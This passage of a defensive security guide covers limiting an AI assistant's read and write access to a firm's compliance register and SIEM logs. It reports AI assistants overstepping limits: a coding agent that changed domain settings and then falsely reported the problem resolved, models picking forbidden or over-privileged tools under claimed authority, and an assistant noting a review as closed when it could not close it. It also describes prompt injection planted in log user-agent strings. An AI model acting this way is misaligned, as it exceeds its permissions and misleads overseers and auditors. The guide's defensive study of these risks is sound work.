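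Two optional additions to CM-5 fit the register better. As Open Security Architecture reproduces them, one requires two people to authorise changes to chosen "system-level information", and the other limits who can change system-related information in a live environment. Pellworth could reasonably require two people to approve exceptions, changes of approver and anything that deletes history. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risks of two-person approval where safety demands an immediate response, but that is hardly a concern for a control register, because an exception can wait a few hours without endangering anyone.

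NIST has not yet adapted these controls to AI agents, assistants that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. It has a project to write "overlays", which are selections of controls customised for a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one use case for a single agent and another for several agents working together. In its early plans, NIST aimed to take one use case at a time and publish a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

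NIST's main project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. (NIST changed the title that day because of an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.) The page's only overlay outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Compliance teams therefore have to work out for themselves how AC-5 and CM-5 apply to an assistant.

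### Biba's integrity model

Separation of duties limits who may write, while Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, limits writing according to what the writer has already read. NIST still cites Biba's model as an example of a policy that protects the integrity of information, alongside the Bell-LaPadula policy, which protects confidentiality.

The Biba model gives every user, program and record an integrity level. A record's level represents how far people can trust it to be correct. In the strict version of the model, a program may not read anything below its own level or write anything above it. This version would be useless for a log assistant, because attackers write some of what it has to read.

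Another version, known as the low-water-mark policy, suits assistants better. A program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level of the program = the lower of (its current level, the level of the record)

It may write to a record only if its own level is at least as high as the record's.

Suppose Pellworth gives approved policies, control records and test results level 3, text written by staff level 2, and text that outsiders can write level 1. The assistant starts at level 3 and investigates the failing test:

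| What the assistant reads | Level of the record | Assistant's level afterwards | May it write to the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control record | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Result of the failing test | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Access management policy | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Access review, with reviewers' comments | 2 | 2 | No |
| Sign-in log, with user agents | 1 | 1 | No |

Once the assistant has read the user-agent strings, the policy prevents it from writing to the register, whether the strings contained planted instructions, a false claim about an approved test, or nothing unusual. The policy therefore does not depend on detecting an attack. The assistant can still answer the analyst's question, because the answer is not a level 3 record.

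The drawback is that the assistant's level falls quickly and doesn't recover during the session. In this example, it loses the right to edit the register after reading ordinary comments from Pellworth's own staff. Most useful questions in compliance work probably involve a ticket, a comment or a log, so if the rule were applied strictly, the assistant would hardly ever edit records.

Better queries can help a little. If the log search returns only a count of successful sign-ins to the contractor's exact account name, no text written by a stranger enters the assistant's context. Pellworth could reasonably treat the count as level 3 if it trusts the log collection.

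Starting a new session also restores the assistant's integrity level, but only if nothing carries over. A summary of the old session would bring in the low-integrity text, as would a note the assistant left in the register. The note should keep a label showing its low integrity level. Under NIST's strictest form of access control, a program may not choose the security labels on records it creates. This rule would prevent the assistant from marking its own note as trustworthy.

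There still has to be a trusted way to correct the register when an investigation based on logs finds an error. In practice, a person with authority usually checks the facts first. Clark and Wilson's later integrity model covers this kind of checked change.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two recent rules of thumb reach a similar conclusion from experience with AI products. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three abilities in one assistant:

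- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information outside.

An attacker can trick an assistant into leaking private data if the assistant can read that data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an exploit of GitHub's official MCP server as an example. The server could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, read private projects, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. An attacker could use an issue to make an assistant put private data in a pull request, so the assistant's write access allowed the data to leak.

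That example came from security research and demonstrated theft. Tenet's attack, described earlier, is closer to the danger for control records because the coding agent changed a company's domain settings and then reported the problem as resolved.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
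- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An assistant that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

Both rules restrict what the assistant can do instead of relying on a filter to recognise attacks. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) discusses a study that explains why. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, revising their attempts until something worked. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

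Willison also acknowledges in that article that the trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that reads logs and edits the control register, but can't send anything outside Pellworth, avoids the trifecta and can still mark a failing control as "OK". The Rule of Two covers this case because changing a record counts as property C.

The Rule of Two also has a gap. Its original diagram marked an assistant as safe if it handled untrusted input (A) and could change things (C) but had no access to anything sensitive. Willison objected that this combination can do harm without any private data, and Meta's team later made the diagram clearer. A control register needs protection from false entries even if customers can see much of it, and a compliance team could overlook this by reasoning that the register isn't private.

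The three rules give different answers for an assistant that has just read attacker-written logs:

| What else the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Biba, low-water-mark policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data and send messages outside | Avoid this combination | Needs supervision | Does not address theft |
| Edit a register that counts as sensitive, with no way to send data out | Outside the rule | Needs supervision | May not write |
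| Edit a register that holds nothing sensitive | Outside the rule | Within the limit of two | May not write |

Biba's model fits the register best, while the trifecta is a better guide to what the assistant might leak. Pellworth needs protection against both.

The Rule of Two and Biba's model can also work together. Meta allows an assistant to change its set of properties during a session if the change breaks the path of an attack. In its example, an assistant first uses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Pellworth could similarly remove the write tools as soon as the assistant reads its first log entry. The software around the model would have to remove them, because planted text might cause the model to keep them.

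Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an assistant's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also treats misinformation in an assistant's answer as a less serious outcome. That seems right for a travel assistant, but a false answer is more serious in compliance work because it can end up as audit evidence.

### How ten wrong records can pass an audit

An assistant also makes ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. Suppose Pellworth's assistant makes 500 updates to the compliance platform each month, which is about four for each control, and 98% of them are correct. That accuracy is an assumption, and it leaves 10 wrong records:

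500 × 0.02 = 10

An auditor then picks 25 of the 500 updates at random. To miss every mistake, all 10 wrong records have to be among the 475 that the auditor leaves out. The first has 475 chances in 500 of being there. If it is, the second has 474 in the remaining 499, and so on down to the tenth:

475/500 × 474/499 × 473/498 × … × 466/491 ≈ 0.596

The auditor therefore misses all 10 about 60% of the time. A quicker estimate gives each of the 25 picks a 98% chance of being correct, and 0.98^25 is about 0.603.

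Larger samples help, but they soon become expensive:

| Updates checked, out of 500 | Chance of missing all 10 wrong records |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60% |
| 60 | 28% |
| 129 | 5% |

These figures slightly overstate the auditor's ability to catch wrong records, because they are based on the assumption that anyone who picks a wrong record will recognise it. A wrong status with evidence attached may look normal until someone checks the payroll database.

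Waiting for an annual audit makes matters worse. At the same rate, the assistant would make 6,000 updates in a year, and 120 would be wrong, twelve times as many as in a month. A random sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 60% of the time, because the chance of missing them depends almost entirely on the error rate and the sample size.

A more accurate assistant doesn't solve this either. At 99.8% accuracy, only one of the month's 500 updates would be wrong, but the auditor would miss it 95% of the time. If that update had removed the payroll database from a test, the assistant's high accuracy would not make the error less serious.

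It makes more sense to choose the sample by how much harm a wrong update could do. Suppose 480 of the 500 updates are notes and 20 are changes to statuses, tests or exceptions. An auditor with time for 25 checks can examine all 20 of those changes and five notes. Some wrong notes will get through, but the auditor will have looked at every change that could hide a failing control.

### The case for write access

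Registers that only people can update are often wrong as well. Staff forget to attach proof, don't update descriptions after a system changes, and put off corrections because an audit is months away. If Pellworth's IT team had disabled the contractor's account in September and only the proof was missing from the record, an assistant could find it and make the correction within minutes.

Redoubt Forge describes the clerical work for a team of three that maintains CMMC Level 2, a cybersecurity standard for US defence contractors, across two systems. The team has to keep fresh evidence and an up-to-date description for each of 220 control implementations. The article also describes a team that spends 60% of its time collecting evidence, but it gives no source for the figure, and Redoubt Forge sells software that automates the work. The complaint is still easy to believe, because people who spend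 their days collecting screenshots have less time to ask whether a control works.

An assistant's accuracy has to be compared with how accurate the records would be without it. If more than 2% of them would be wrong, an assistant that gets 98% right could leave fewer errors overall. But its errors would be harder to notice, because a wrong update from this morning looks current, while an old record usually has an old date that gives a reader some reason to doubt it.

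Redoubt Forge divides compliance work into mechanical tasks and judgements, and reserves the judgements for people. The mechanical tasks include collecting a system's settings, comparing them with an approved baseline and recording the result. The judgements include accepting a risk, approving an exception, deciding which rules apply to a system and removing a control from an assessment. Its product has three modes, which apply safe and well-defined fixes automatically, wait for approval of riskier ones, and leave policy decisions entirely to staff.

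This division is sensible, but it is a better argument for automation than for giving an AI assistant write access. Mechanical work follows fixed rules, so an ordinary scheduled program can do it without a language model. The program will collect the same settings in the same way every night, and it won't follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a user-agent string. An assistant is useful for less regular work, such as finding the right ticket, explaining why a test failed or noticing that a description no longer matches a system.

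At Pellworth, that work would justify a few direct writes:

- The assistant may add a note, with a label that the platform applies to show that an AI wrote it and which records it read.
- It may attach a new piece of evidence, but not replace or remove an old one, and the evidence does not count towards a control's status until a person accepts it.
- It may ask the platform to run an existing test again, but not edit the test or override the result.

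These writes can still cause trouble. The assistant can copy a false claim from a log into a note, or waste an auditor's time with irrelevant attachments. But each write adds something that a person can ignore or remove, and none can turn a failing control into a passing one without a fresh test result or a person's decision. They would also cover much of the clerical work. In the September case, the assistant could attach the proof that the account was gone, and the analyst would only have to check and accept it.

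Pellworth would not let the assistant make any of the other changes in the ranking directly. The assistant could still save time by drafting changes for someone else to make when they involve a status, a replacement document, a test, an exception or an owner. Pellworth would not let it draft deletions of history or changes to its own permissions, because it has no good reason to make either.

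## Setting what the assistant may read

An assistant that can't edit records can still read far more than its job needs, and anything it reads can appear in an answer. Its read scope is the set of records, fields and dates it can retrieve. If nobody sets this scope, the assistant can read whatever its credential allows.

### From a task to a list of records

It is easiest to set the scope for one type of task at a time:

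1. Name the task narrowly enough that staff can tell whether a request belongs to it. "Help with compliance" is too broad, but "explain why an automated control test is failing" will do.
2. List the questions the assistant must answer to finish the task.
3. Work out which records answer each question, down to the fields and dates.
4. Grant access to those records and nothing else.
5. Widen the scope only when a real request fails because something was missing.

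If an administrator starts with the questions the assistant has to answer, any log table that isn't needed to answer them stays closed. An administrator who skips the second step and starts from the data will ask whether the assistant might ever need each table, and the answer is nearly always yes.

Pellworth goes through these steps before anyone knows which test will fail. In the compliance platform, the assistant gets the control record, the test result, whatever the test checks, and the policy behind it. In the SIEM, it gets three of the 40 log tables: account changes, sign-ins, and a table showing whether each system has been delivering its logs. Pellworth assumes that most failures have a recent cause, so it grants the last 7 of the 365 days. Counting one day of one table as a table-day, the assistant can read 21 of 14,600:

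(3 × 7) / (40 × 365) = 21 / 14,600 ≈ 0.14%

The assistant's seven days of entries are too few when the analyst asks about the access review on 1 October. They begin on 25 September, but the review record shows that the contractor left on 14 August. The record therefore shows that the assistant also needs the entries about this one account over the 49 days since the contractor left.

Three tables for 49 days make 147 table-days, or about 1% of the total. That is seven times the first figure, but the new grant exposes much less if it replaces the old one. If 300 people each sign in ten times a day, seven days of sign-ins contain 21,000 entries showing when and where everyone worked. The contractor's account may have only one or two entries in all 49 days. Table-days measure how much of the SIEM the assistant can reach but not how sensitive the data is, because a day of sign-ins counts the same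 as a day of printer faults.

The reason for widening a scope should come from a source that outsiders can't write to. If an attacker puts "full details are in the payroll audit table" in a user-agent string, the assistant may well ask for that table, and a system that grants such requests automatically would let the attacker choose the scope. Pellworth's software automatically extends the date range for an account that a reviewer has flagged, but a person has to approve any other expansion of the scope.

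### Borrowed permissions and separate accounts

The assistant needs an identity to request a record. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access, where a program acts for a signed-in user, from app-only access, where it acts under its own identity.

Delegated access is common in security and compliance products. Besides Vanta, the log product Graylog limits each query to the user's own role, according to Help Net Security's *Graylog advances explainable AI and automated workflows for faster threat detection* (2026). *Optro launches MCP server for governed GRC data access* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a compliance platform whose assistant connection follows the user's role, team and permissions. A junior analyst therefore can't use the assistant to read anything they couldn't open directly.

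An assistant that inherits a senior user's access can read far more than it needs to answer a simple question. Pellworth's head of security can open all 40 log tables for the full year, every exception record, and the notes of investigations into staff. If she asks why one test is failing, her assistant can read all of these, though she would probably have opened only two or three screens to answer the question herself. The assistant can run dozens of searches in the same time, and planted text can influence which ones it runs.

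A separate account avoids this because the organisation can limit it to a few permissions, regardless of who is asking. It also suits work that runs with nobody signed in, such as a nightly check of all 120 controls. Delegated access is usually a poor choice for such automation, according to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*.

But everyone who uses the assistant then shares the account's permissions, so if the account can open exception records, a trainee can read them by asking the assistant. A shared account also makes it harder to tell who asked for what. Some products make accidental sharing less likely. For example, when someone shares an app that uses Microsoft's Sentinel connector, each new user has to create a separate connection.

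### The confused deputy

The trainee's request is an example of the confused deputy problem, which takes its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler is a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. The operating system let this one write to any file in its home directory, SYSX, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

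It is hard to say whose mistake this was. The compiler needed its permission, and the operating system checked that permission correctly. The programmers couldn't have written the compiler to refuse names in SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name yet. The compiler had its own authority as well as the user's, and its request didn't show which it was using.

The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

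An assistant with its own account is in the same position as the compiler. When the trainee asks for an exception record, the assistant passes the request on under its own account, which may read exceptions, so the compliance platform allows it. If the request also carries the trainee's identity, the platform can check the trainee's permissions too and refuse if the trainee may not read the record.

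That check doesn't help when the misleading request comes from a log. If the head of security is signed in, text planted there can lead the assistant to fetch anything she may read, and every check on her identity will pass. Only a limit based on the task would stop the assistant from fetching the staff investigations while answering a question about an access review.

### Taking the intersection

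The assistant should therefore be able to read a record only if the user may read it, the assistant may read it and the task requires it:

effective access = user's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "intersection", the items that appear in every set. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines effective permission under delegated access as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. This section adds the task as a third set, which is usually the smallest.

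Suppose that Pellworth allows its assistant 12 of the 40 log tables across all tasks. The result for the failing test depends on who asks:

| Who asks | Tables the user may read | Tables the assistant may read | Tables the task needs | Tables it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 40 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Junior analyst without access to account changes | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Nightly check, nobody signed in | Does not apply | 12 | 3 | 3 |

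The assistant has to tell the junior analyst that it couldn't check whether IT had disabled the account. No user's permissions limit what the nightly check can read, so Pellworth has to restrict who can read its results. Otherwise, the junior analyst could get the missing information from the morning report.

In many permission systems, including Microsoft's Azure, roles add up, so someone with one role that covers three tables and another that covers all 40 can read all 40. Giving the assistant a narrow role doesn't limit what it can read until an administrator removes the broad one.

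### Five dimensions of read scope

Choosing tables is only the first part of setting a scope. Pellworth narrows the failing-test task in five ways:

| Dimension | What Pellworth allows | What a looser setting would add |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Three log tables and four kinds of compliance record | Email logs, payroll queries, staff investigations |
| Row | Entries about the flagged account, plus the delivery status of each system's logs | Every employee's sign-ins |
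| Field | For sign-ins, the time, account, result and source address | User agents |
| Date range | 14 August to 1 October | Months of the contractor's ordinary work |
| Volume | 50 rows per query and 200 per session | Enough to copy a table piece by piece |

Limits on which rows the assistant can read need careful wording. In Azure Monitor, which stores Sentinel's ordinary log tables, an administrator can attach conditions to a role. The conditions can either list what the role may read or allow everything except listed exclusions.

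Microsoft's *Configure granular RBAC in Azure Monitor* uses exclusions to keep junior analysts from seeing records of the chief executive's sign-ins and computer. The computer's name is "CEOlaptop" in the instructions but "CEOlaptop1" in the finished code. The condition needs an exact match, so if an administrator enters the wrong name, the laptop's records stay visible without an error. The same mistake in a list of permitted computers would block access instead, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred such lists.

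The example also leaves every other table open, including any that mention the chief executive. The conditions filter rows by the value in a column, but they don't hide the column itself. To remove a field such as the user agent, Pellworth has to leave it out of the query that the assistant's tool runs.

A limit on each query does little unless the session is also limited. The Sentinel connector described earlier allows 100 calls a minute. At 50 rows per call, an assistant could collect 5,000 rows a minute and all 21,000 of the week's sign-ins in under five minutes.

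### What over-reading exposes

Logs often contain data that nobody meant to store. A logged web address can be a working password-reset link, and an error message can include the key to a database. Even an ordinary sign-in table shows when each employee starts work and where they travel, which is personal data that few people at Pellworth have reason to see.

Exception records are short, but they may be the most dangerous records in the compliance platform. An approved exception might record that the payroll database won't require a second proof of identity until 31 January. An attacker who read it would learn about the weakness without having to probe for it, and would also know how long it was due to last.

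The harm also depends on where the text can go. Sentinel's MCP server works with several AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, and the model depends on which one the user connects. With an outside product, every successful search sends log entries out of the SIEM, even when no attacker is involved. Pellworth should settle what the model's provider may keep before connecting anything.

A secret can leak through the assistant's answer as well as through any email or web tools it has. An analyst may paste the answer into a ticket that a supplier can read, or into a document for a customer. Filters can try to catch secrets on each of these routes, but it is much simpler to prevent the assistant from retrieving them.

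### Redaction and how it fails

Redaction removes or masks sensitive values before the assistant reads a record. Dropping a whole field is the most reliable method, because the software doesn't have to recognise which values are sensitive. This won't work for free text that the assistant needs, such as an error message. In free text, software can look for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number, or replace each name with a code so the assistant can still tell when two entries concern the same person.

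Pattern matching misses secrets in unexpected places. For example, people sometimes type their password into the username box, and the log stores it as the username of a failed sign-in. Pattern matching misses the password because it has no fixed pattern, and a successful sign-in from the same address a few seconds later will often reveal whose it is.

Codes can also fail to hide people's identities. If software calculates the codes from usernames with a known formula, anyone with a staff list can apply the formula to every name and match the results. Random codes prevent this, but other details in a record can still identify someone, such as a leaving date of 14 August when only one contractor left that day.

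Redaction can also remove evidence the assistant needs. If Pellworth masks every source address, the assistant can't tell that the sign-in on 3 September came from outside the company's network. A reasonable compromise is to replace each address with "office", "company VPN" or "elsewhere", and let the analyst see the original.

Leaks through copied data are probably the hardest failure to prevent. Microsoft warns that its row conditions don't protect data that Sentinel has copied into incidents or bookmarks, or that someone has exported. These conditions control access rather than redact data, but redaction that covers only the log search has the same weakness. If an analyst pastes the original entry into an incident, the assistant can read it there. Pellworth therefore has to redact the output of every tool the assistant can use.

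### Read permissions in Microsoft Sentinel

The simplest way to connect an assistant to Microsoft Sentinel gives it very wide read access. Microsoft requires at least the Security Reader role, one of five roles it lists as able to read every workspace (a container for log tables) in the Sentinel data lake, Sentinel's long-term log store. Both people and programs with their own accounts can hold this role.

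The triage tools, which fetch incidents and alerts and search for threats, are limited to the user's existing permissions. Microsoft describes this as enforcing least privilege. It stops users from going beyond their roles, but a senior user's role covers far more than one task needs.

One of the general tools runs any query the model writes. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the three users most at risk. The agent finds four relevant tables, searches for more with broader terms, writes a query that fails, corrects it, and then runs another for more detail. This is a sensible way to investigate, but the model decides how much to read as it goes.

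Saved queries are Sentinel's best remedy. An administrator writes a query, marks the values that may vary, and saves it as a tool. According to Microsoft, these tools control exactly which data an agent can reason over. Microsoft requires at least the Security Operator role to create or change a tool. A Security Reader can only call it, so an assistant with that role can't change its own limits.

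Pellworth's saved query accepts an account name and a start date, and returns four fields and at most 50 rows. The model still chooses both input values. The workspace saved with a tool is also only a default, which applies when the prompt doesn't specify another.

A saved query limits the tool but doesn't change the Security Reader role. If the assistant also has the general query tool, or the analyst connects a second AI product that has it, the role still gives access to every workspace. Pellworth therefore has to connect its own tools and leave out the general ones.

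Sentinel's newer row-level scoping may not get around this. It lets an administrator tag rows and restrict a user to certain tags, but the user's broadest permission takes priority here too. In Microsoft's example, a user has both a restricted role and the Global Reader role, so the restriction doesn't affect them on some tables. Security Reader, which the assistant's tools require, is on the same list of roles that can read every workspace, so it probably has the same effect.

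Microsoft (2026) plans to move customers automatically to a single permission system for Sentinel and its Defender products between late September and December 2026, importing their existing roles. In announcing the system for Sentinel, tomasbeerthuis (2026) notes that role assignments can automatically include future data sources. This is convenient for a security team, but an assistant's read scope can then grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Pellworth should review its scopes again after the move.

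### When a narrow scope hides the evidence

A narrow scope can lead the assistant to give a wrong answer. Under its original seven-day limit, Pellworth's assistant would have searched only from 25 September and answered "no sign-ins found". That would have been true of the days it searched, but the contractor had signed in on 3 September.

Row-level scoping in Sentinel can cause the same error and make it harder to spot. Microsoft tags only newly collected data, and restricted users can't see untagged rows. If Pellworth had introduced tags on 20 September, a restricted analyst who searched on 1 October for all sign-ins since 14 August would see none from before 20 September. The result would still show the requested date range.

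Missing tables can have a similar effect. Sentinel's tool for assessing a user returns an error if certain tables are missing, but assesses the risk anyway if others are. The equivalent tool for web addresses adds a disclaimer listing what was missing, which an assistant summarising the result could easily leave out.

The assistant's software should therefore treat an empty result differently depending on how it came about:

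| Result of the search | What it may mean | Answer the assistant may give |
|---|---|---|
| No rows, with complete logs and the full period in scope | Nobody used the account | "Not used" |
| No rows, but a filter applied or some logs were missing | Nobody used the account, or the evidence is out of sight | "Records incomplete" |
| Access denied | The scope leaves out something the task needs, or the assistant has strayed from the task | "Records incomplete", naming the table |

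Azure Monitor's query log has a column recording whether an access condition applied to each search, so software can look for searches that returned nothing while a condition was in force. Pellworth's table of log deliveries shows when the payroll database has stopped sending its logs.

A comparison count can also help check an empty result. The software counts all sign-ins to the payroll database since 14 August and gives the assistant only the total. If there were 1,400 sign-ins and none came from the contractor's account, the empty result is informative. If the total is also zero, something is probably wrong with the logs or the scope. The software needs wider access than the assistant to do this, but it runs one fixed query and reads no instructions.

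Telling users about a filter can reveal information. A junior analyst who learns that the system withheld six rows about a colleague may guess that there is an investigation. Pellworth reports that a filter applied, but not how many rows it withheld.

Denied searches also show where to widen the scope. Suppose the assistant handles 60 failing tests in a quarter and the system denies it the log of removal requests in nine of them. If analysts opened that log by hand in eight of the nine cases, the task needs the log and Pellworth should add it to the scope. If nobody did, the refusals were probably right. If the assistant suddenly makes a run of requests for unrelated tables just after reading text from outsiders, Pellworth should investigate them as a possible attack.

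If Pellworth's assistant keeps refusing to answer reasonable questions, Pellworth's analysts will probably start copying records into AI chat tools by hand, as Mitchell reports staff in many organisations still do with risk and compliance records. None of the limits on rows, fields or dates will apply to what they paste.

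## Blocking writes and choosing where to enforce the block

Pellworth wants its assistant to add notes, attach new evidence and rerun tests, but not to change anything else in the register. An enforcement point is whatever blocks those other changes, and Pellworth can choose from five.

Suppose an analyst types "Can you sort this control out before the audit?" and the model tries to remove the payroll database from the failing test. The prompt could have included an instruction never to edit tests. The client could have hidden the "update test" tool. A gateway, a program between the client and the server that checks every call, could block this one. The server could reject it because the assistant's account is read-only. The data store could reject the change even if the server had accepted it.

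| Enforcement point | What it stops | What gets past it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Many ordinary mistakes and some attacks | Persuasive requests and planted text, depending on the model | Little, though a long list fills the context |
| Tools hidden in the client | Calls to tools the model can't see | Anyone who changes the setting or connects a second client | Checking every user's settings |
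| Gateway | Forbidden calls on every route that passes through it | Calls by another route, and tools with the wrong label | A service to run, rules to maintain, some useful work refused |
| Read-only role or token on the server | Every direct write with that credential | Writes with another credential, and side effects of reading | A separate account for any write the assistant does need |
| Permissions in the data store | Writes that a faulty server lets through | False data that arrives by an approved route | Extra copies, delays, and mistakes that nobody can delete |

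The order runs from weakest to strongest, based on how many other things can go wrong before a write gets through. The last two are also the least selective, because they apply regardless of what the analyst asked for.

### An instruction in the prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well a prompt can restrict a model to its permitted tools. The experiment used descriptions of 507 tools from real services, such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Each tool had a domain label, such as payments, analytics or identity.

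All 200 tasks were attempts to get an assistant from one domain to use a tool from another. In 50 of them, the user asked for the forbidden action directly, and in another 50 the user only implied it. In 50 more, the user claimed special authority. For example, one user told an analytics assistant "I'm the CFO" and ordered it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. In the last 50, the user began with a harmless request and followed it with a forbidden one.

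Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, they had no instructions about which tools to use. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instructions | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Gateway |
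|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract says that models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those rates come from the condition with no instructions. They show how strongly the tasks encouraged models to use the forbidden tools, and only the middle column shows whether instructions in the prompt stopped them.

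The prompt's effect depended heavily on the model. It nearly solved the problem for Llama but cut Qwen's rate by less than a quarter. On requests that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose the wrong tool in 58% of tasks with the list and 52% without it. Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku, succeeding 96% of the time with no instructions and still 22% of the time with the list.

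These rates may be too high for an ordinary assistant, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline a request. In a second experiment the models could decline, and 100 of the requests needed a tool outside the permitted set. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku called no tool for 99% of these requests, Qwen for only 35% and Llama for 13%. The tools Qwen and Llama called for the rest were not necessarily forbidden.

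The 37% is the worst model's result with the one good prompt Uppala tried, and a better prompt might reduce it. All three models are also small or fairly old by late 2026. But in Shah's LogJack experiment, too, an instruction not to act worked on most models and failed on one, so a model's own restraint can't replace a block.

A short instruction is still useful because it prevents many calls that a stronger block would otherwise have to refuse. A long one is less practical. Uppala estimates that listing permissions for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to every request.

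### When a model picks the more powerful tool

An assistant can also do more than it should without breaking any instruction. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model can use either a narrow tool or a broad one. In the paper's example, a user asks about a calendar. One tool reads only the calendar, while another opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

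Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task, so no model needed a broad one. The test software made calls to the narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The model then had up to five turns to try again, switch to another narrow tool, or move to a broad one. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

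Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The two worst were small models, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failed calls caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. So 48 of its 53 over-privileged choices came after a failed call.

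The kind of excess also matters for compliance work. LLaMA-3.1-8B used a tool that bypassed a safety check or approval step in 74.1% of the scenarios that offered one. GPT-5.2 did this in 5.2%, but in 16.5% of a separate group of scenarios, it made a permanent change when a temporary one would have been enough. In a control register, such a change could be an exception with no end date.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer narrow tools worked better, though less well once those tools had failed. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices reduced Qwen3-8B's rate, but only to 27.0% of scenarios.

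These were simulations with artificially interchangeable tools, and Yang and colleagues gave the models permission to use all six. The results are still another reason for Pellworth to leave out Sentinel's general query tool, which the assistant might well use if its saved sign-in query timed out. Pellworth should also make refusals easy to distinguish from technical failures. A message such as "this call is not permitted" gives a model less reason to keep trying alternatives than "connection error" does.

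### Tools hidden in the client

Many AI applications let a user switch off individual tools. Vanta points its customers to this setting for tools they don't want an assistant to call. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lets users choose groups of tools by adding the groups' names to the connection address.

The model then doesn't see the other tools and is unlikely to call them. But the account behind the connection can still do everything it could before. If the analyst connects a second AI application and forgets the setting, that application will see all the tools. A model can also try to call a hidden tool, perhaps because planted text mentioned it. Millstone and colleagues therefore consider hiding tools insufficient on its own, since any tool that can still be called needs a check at the time of the call.

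Client settings are also hard to manage across a company. If Pellworth has 20 analysts, it has 20 lists to check, and people can change them at any time. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, faced this problem before it expanded write access to its internal systems, and concluded that it couldn't depend on every employee to configure every agent perfectly or to watch every call. *WriteGuard* describes the controls Cloudflare built in response, which it is now offering to customers in a private beta.

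A list of hidden tools can also go out of date. In August, *Now Available*, a Secureframe blog post (Bonnie, 2026), described more than 100 tools in 38 categories. Secureframe now documents 112 tools in 41 categories. A client that hides only listed tools would automatically show the new ones, so a client that shows only listed tools is safer, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

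### A gateway and its 0%

A gateway moves the decision out of each analyst's application into one place that the company controls. Uppala's version checks twice:

1. The assistant presents a signed token that states its role.
2. The gateway looks up which labels that role may use and returns only the tools that carry them.
3. When the assistant calls a tool, the gateway checks the label again before passing the call on.

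The second check catches a call to a tool that the assistant never saw on its list.

The 0% in Uppala's results follows from this design, so it isn't evidence of how well the models behaved. A model can't successfully call a tool that the gateway refuses to run. But the guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The token is genuine, and nobody has stolen the key that signs it.
- Every tool has the right label. If someone labels "update test" as a reading tool, the gateway will let it through.
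- The assistant can't pass the task to another assistant with broader permissions.
- Every call goes through the gateway. If the assistant can also run commands on a machine that holds an access key, it can call the server directly.
- No permitted tool can produce the forbidden result by itself.

A zero also doesn't mean that the assistant does something sensible instead. Even with the gateway in place, Llama called a permitted tool for 71 of the 100 requests that those tools couldn't satisfy. Similarly, an assistant that can't close Pellworth's access review might add a note saying that the review is closed.

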